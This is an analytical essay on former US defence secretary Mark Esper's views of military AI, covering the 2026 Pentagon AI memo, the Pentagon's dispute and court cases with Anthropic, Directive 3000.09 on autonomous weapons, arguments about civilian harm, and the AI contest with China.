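Hegseth neither mentioned the five principles nor repealed them. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) called them "conspicuously absent" and warned that commanders might reach different conclusions about how much human control they still had to keep. But the principles remain in force, since nine months later GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* still treated them as current and defined Responsible AI as the approach that puts them into effect.

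The principles have less practical force than that suggests. Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI policy into line with his memorandum, and set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. Because the principles are policy, the board could presumably waive rules based on them. He also listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, although the principle that AI be reliable depends on testing. Staff could probably follow both the memorandum and the principles, but 30 days is a short time to find out how a new model performs in each job the military has for it.

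### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's contract language soon conflicted with the terms set by Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Claude had been the first leading commercial model to run on the government's classified networks. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating over Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. Anthropic agreed to drop its usage restrictions except those on mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons.

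In late February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that if it refused to allow all lawful uses, he might label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act on the grounds that it was essential to national security. Those two positions seem contradictory.

The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not decide how the country fights. Emil Michael, an under secretary, told The Daily Wire that he could not predict every use of AI over the next twenty years. Anthropic had offered exceptions for cases such as responding to a Chinese hypersonic missile, but he thought a list of exceptions would never be complete. He added that Congress was free to act, and said of the department's own internal policies, "we'll follow them". A senior official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the military was responsible for using the tools legally. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic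 blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that government lawyers told the court the company might withdraw its technology at any time because of its views on AI safety.

Anthropic replied that it had no way to control its models once they were deployed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS News that the company still wanted to work with the military if it could keep its two limits. Some former national security officials later took Anthropic's side. Vincent (2026) reported for the news site DefenseScoop that they argued the Pentagon had not explained why it should have the capability for mass domestic surveillance, or how it could use that capability lawfully.

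Esper's principles could not have settled this dispute, because they don't mention surveillance and they permit autonomous weapons. Michael gave an assurance that the Pentagon would follow its own policies, but a defence secretary can rewrite those alone, whereas changing a contract takes both parties. A company therefore has good reason to want its limits in the contract. The Pentagon also has good reason to refuse, because voters can remove a government that misuses force but have no such power over a software supplier.

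The dispute also suggests that the principles did not build confidence, at least with Anthropic, which did not accept the Pentagon's internal rules as a substitute for its own. Other AI developers agreed to "all lawful use", though not necessarily because the principles persuaded them.

On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The government normally reserves that label for foreign adversaries. Even so, by May the administration was looking for a way to use Mythos, then the company's most powerful model, against cyber threats. The Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

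Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company and described the government's record of its reasons as "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the supply chain risk label (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

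On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials, including Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence, supported the request and warned that the ruling would let any administration punish a contractor that had fallen out of favour. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

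## How have his views on autonomous weapons and the race with China developed?

Esper has changed his position on autonomous weapons more than his position on China. In 2019 he described AI that would find targets for a soldier, who would then decide whether to fire. In March 2026 he asked why the military shouldn't use an autonomous weapon if it would kill fewer civilians than a young soldier. He still says the United States must lead China in AI, but he now describes a contest lasting decades. He blames the Pentagon's slowness on the way it buys technology, which he has a financial interest in changing.

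### The tank and the dogfight

Esper gave his clearest example of human control while answering questions after his November 2019 speech. He said tank crews today look out over the battlefield and call out enemy targets, with some help from sensors. He imagined AI connected to all those sensors, constantly scanning the horizon. Within milliseconds it would distinguish a civilian truck from an enemy vehicle, then identify which enemy had its turret pointed at the crew and was the most immediate threat. It could also turn the gun towards that target. Esper said "the man in the loop" would then decide whether to pull the trigger.

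The person still makes the final decision, but by the time the gun has turned, the AI has already sorted the hostile vehicles from the harmless ones and chosen which to target first. A commander who thinks another tank is about to fire may have only a second or two to disagree, which may not be long enough to notice that the software has mistaken a farm truck for an armoured vehicle.

In September 2020 Esper said that AI's role in the use of lethal force was "to support human decision-makers, not replace them". He had just told the audience about a contest run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), in which an AI pilot beat an experienced Air Force pilot in all five rounds of simulated F-16 dogfights. This was an awkward example for his principle, because the AI flew and fired without any human help. The simulation also gave it the other aircraft's exact position, which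 real sensors often can't provide.

Esper announced that a contest between real aircraft would follow in 2024. It took place slightly early, in September 2023, when an AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights over California against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA revealed the flights in April 2024 and said the safety pilots aboard the X-62A had not needed to take over during the dogfights, but it didn't say who won. The test showed that AI could manoeuvre safely at close range in a real jet, but not that it could beat a human pilot.

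### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Throughout Esper's time in office, Pentagon policy allowed weapons with less human control than his imaginary tank. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. Kathleen Hicks approved a revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes three categories of weapon, which are easy to apply to the tank:

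| Category | What the person does | How the tank would work |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, or "human in the loop" | Selects the targets | It fires only at what the commander has chosen |
| Human-supervised, or "human on the loop" | Watches and can stop an attack | It fires unless the commander stops it |
| Autonomous, or "human out of the loop" | Activates the weapon | It picks targets and fires by itself |

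The directive permits all three, as long as commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually. A commander could therefore satisfy the directive by sending an autonomous weapon into a particular area for an hour, knowing what it was likely to attack, without seeing any of the targets.

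The rules on testing are more demanding. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for instructions. If machine learning changes how the weapon behaves, testing must start again. Senior officials must approve weapons covered by the policy before formal development and again before fielding.

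The deputy secretary can waive that senior review for "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waivers and the ambiguity of the directive's key terms. Congress has since partly addressed the complaint about waivers by requiring the Pentagon to report them.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive again and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December. By law, the Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so some members of Congress may know more than the public.

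Trump's memorandum could lead to a looser or stricter revision, because he told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to use only AI that people can monitor and correct. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned Hegseth that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) also worried that an enemy might trick an American weapon into causing such an incident in an allied country, to make the ally close its bases or airspace to US forces.

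That same month the Senate Armed Services Committee backed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This would make the phrase harder for a defence secretary to drop, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* pointed out that the bill did not say what such judgment would look like.

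The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to start work by October 2027. The command would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters.

### The 19-year-old infantryman

Esper made his newer argument for autonomous weapons in March 2026, about a month into the war with Iran, at an event sponsored by the drone maker Skydio. According to Axios' *I don't think it's near an end any time soon*, he said that of course people should worry about civilian casualties. But if an autonomous system was "less likely to kill a civilian" than a 19-year-old infantryman, he asked, "why not employ that tool?" He did not claim that any existing weapon met this condition.

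This is a change from the tank, where a person decided on every shot and Esper did not suggest that better software might make that unnecessary. It is consistent with his 2020 statement only if the "human decision-maker" is the commander who sends the weapon out, rather than the soldier who would have fired it.

Esper did not explain in 2019 why a person should pull the trigger. He may have believed that killing always required a human decision, in which case he has changed his mind. It seems more likely that he thought people were better at judging targets and is now applying the same test to better machines, because he defended the tank's AI by its results. He argued that crews would react faster and more of them would come home.

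His argument depends on a comparison that nobody has yet made. Suppose, for illustration, that infantry harm civilians in four of every 100 attacks and an autonomous weapon does so in two. Because the weapon puts no soldier at risk, commanders might use it three times as often. It would then harm civilians in six of 300 attacks, compared with four of 100 for infantry. A fair test has to compare the total harm as well as the rate.

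Rare errors are also hard to measure. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, its testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it errs less than about once in 100 attacks. The trials would have to resemble war, with enemies who hide among civilians and try to fool the sensors. Testers have little combat experience to draw on. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) concludes that nobody has fielded a drone or other platform with full autonomy from start to finish, although it also describes Russia as fielding "fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine.

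The US government argued in a 2018 white paper that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. This is plausible, since a machine doesn't panic and can hold its fire when a soldier might shoot in self-defence, but it doesn't show that any particular weapon is safer.

Esper also left out his own earlier idea that a soldier helped by AI may do better than either alone. For example, the software can spot the turret while the soldier notices that the crew are surrendering. An autonomous weapon should have to outperform that combination, not just an unaided teenage soldier. It might do so when an enemy jams the radio link or an attack comes too fast for anyone to respond, which is when armies most want autonomy.

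Even a weapon that passed this test would raise a problem of accountability. An army can court-martial a soldier who murders civilians, but it can't court-martial a machine. The usual reply is that the people who authorise or operate the weapon remain responsible. The Department of Defense requires them to act with care and follow the law of war. That covers a reckless commander, but not a careful one whose well-tested weapon fails in a way nobody foresaw. Still, soldiers' honest mistakes often go unpunished too, and it would be strange to accept more civilian deaths just to have someone to blame. A better solution would be to hold the officials who approve a weapon responsible for its failures.

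Unpredictability is a more serious objection. A frightened infantryman makes one mistake, but thousands of drones running the same software can all make that mistake together. An enemy might discover a way to make ambulances look like missile launchers, and nobody could foresee this from the average error rate in earlier tests. Supporters can reply that engineers can correct every copy of the software at once, whereas an army has to train each new recruit, and that limits on how long and where the weapons operate would contain the damage. But somebody must notice the fault and still be able to reach the weapons, which is difficult if the military built them to work without a radio link.

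### How Esper now sees the contest with China

In Semafor's *Ex-Pentagon chief* (2023), a July 2023 interview with Esper, the reporter called the AI contest with China "existential". Esper said that the United States had to "get there first", as he had in 2019, and then dominate. But he now distinguished AI from the atomic bomb. The United States clearly won the race for the bomb by exploding one first, while he expected AI to be "an ongoing race for dominance" that would last for decades and be harder to judge.

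In 2023, Semafor reported that China was close to overtaking the United States in some military uses of AI, particularly surveillance and image analysis, while the United States was ahead in language. Esper attributed China's strength to its spying on its own people.

In November 2025, Esper told Tectonic, a defence technology publication, that only China and Russia were "existential" threats to the United States, because both had nuclear arms. He still considered China the greatest threat of the century.

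Esper's account of the Pentagon's problems is more useful than his warnings. In 2023 he said that the United States "does not have an innovation problem" but that the Pentagon struggles to adopt what others invent. His own difficulties with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center support his claim.

He and Deborah Lee James, a former Air Force secretary, led a commission on the problem at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It made ten recommendations in 2023, and the main ones were about money. The Pentagon usually gives each programme its own budget line. If one drone fails and a rival design succeeds, officials may need Congress's permission to move a large sum from the first to the second. The commission wanted senior acquisition officials to manage related programmes as a single portfolio, and Congress to merge budget lines and let officials shift more money without its approval.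 It also proposed a fund to carry successful prototypes into production, a stage at which small companies often run out of money.

These changes would probably speed up adoption, but they would also weaken Congress's control. Separate budget lines let members see a bad project and stop paying for it.

Two years later, Esper was pleased that Silicon Valley had made a "180-degree turn" towards defence work. He feared investors would give up if Congress and the Pentagon did not reform, and he wanted Congress to start by passing budgets and defence bills on time. He also said he would now make drones a priority for the Army and that Ukraine had "written the book" on using them.

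Esper stands to gain from easier sales to the Pentagon. He is a managing partner at Red Cell Partners, which creates and funds start-ups, and became chairman of its national security practice in 2022. He describes Red Cell as "basically an AI company". One of its firms, DEFCON AI, makes software that helps planners move troops and equipment by air, taking account of weather, enemy action and cost. It signed a $5 million contract with the Air Force in November 2022.

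Three years before he joined Red Cell, Esper already ranked AI first, so his job there can't be the source of that belief, but it is a good reason to check his figures.

### Does China spend three times as much?

In the 2023 interview, Esper said that China was outspending the United States on AI by three to one. Semafor gives no source for this, but it does report estimates from Scale AI, an American company that sells AI services to the Pentagon, of the share each military spent on AI. Applying those shares to the official 2023 defence budgets gives:

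| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Official defence budget | about $225 billion | about $816 billion |
| Share spent on AI | 1–2% | 0.1–0.2% |
| Resulting AI spending | $2.25–4.5 billion | $0.82–1.63 billion |

The two low figures give a ratio of about 2.8 to one, as do the two high ones. The lowest Chinese figure and the highest American one give 1.4 to one, and the highest Chinese figure and the lowest American one give 5.5 to one. Esper's claim is therefore a fair summary of Scale AI's estimates, if he meant military spending.

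The estimates are much less certain. The American share is close to what the Pentagon labels as AI in its budget, which excludes AI built into larger weapons. The fiscal 2021 request included about $2.5 billion for AI and autonomy together, which is within the range the table gives for China two years later. If Scale AI counted broadly for China and narrowly for the United States, most of the gap could disappear. But China's official defence budget omits some military spending, so the true Chinese figure could be higher.

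The claim would be wrong if it referred to the two economies as a whole. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2022 at $47.4 billion in the United States, about 3.5 times the $13.4 billion in China.

More recent evidence on computing also favours the United States. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than America's Nvidia. The estimate compares two sites rather than two countries, and commercial computing power does not automatically help an army. Still, it suggests that Esper was right to worry less about American innovation than about whether the Pentagon could use it.

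### Is it a race?

Critics of the race comparison worry that it makes testing look like lost time. If American officials think China is about to field a new weapon, they have a reason to skip a review, and Chinese officials who see them skip it have a reason to do the same. Both countries could end up with less reliable weapons and no advantage over each other. Hegseth's view that delay is riskier than "imperfect alignment" shows that the pressure to move quickly is real.

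The atomic bomb is also a less encouraging precedent than it seems. The United States began its programme largely because it feared a German bomb, but Germany turned out to be nowhere near building one. The American monopoly then lasted only four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. CSIS uses the same comparison to argue for being first to build software that coordinates autonomous weapons, but its claim that the first nuclear power had an advantage lasting "a generation" is hard to reconcile with the Soviet test.

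An army sometimes lacks conventional ammunition rather than new technology. In *We must help Ukraine now or fight costlier wars later*, Esper (2024) did not mention AI, but noted that people partly blamed the loss of the Ukrainian city of Avdiivka on a shortage of Western artillery shells.

Esper's best answer is that rivals will keep developing these weapons whatever Americans call the contest. CSIS judges that Russia has come closest to full autonomy, with its V2U drone, and is learning from its use in Ukraine. American forces that wait too long may have to face such weapons without knowing how to use or stop them. That is a strong reason to experiment now in training exercises, as CSIS sensibly suggests, but not to send weapons into combat before the tests are finished. If the contest will last for decades, as Esper expects, the United States has time for the months that proper testing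 takes.
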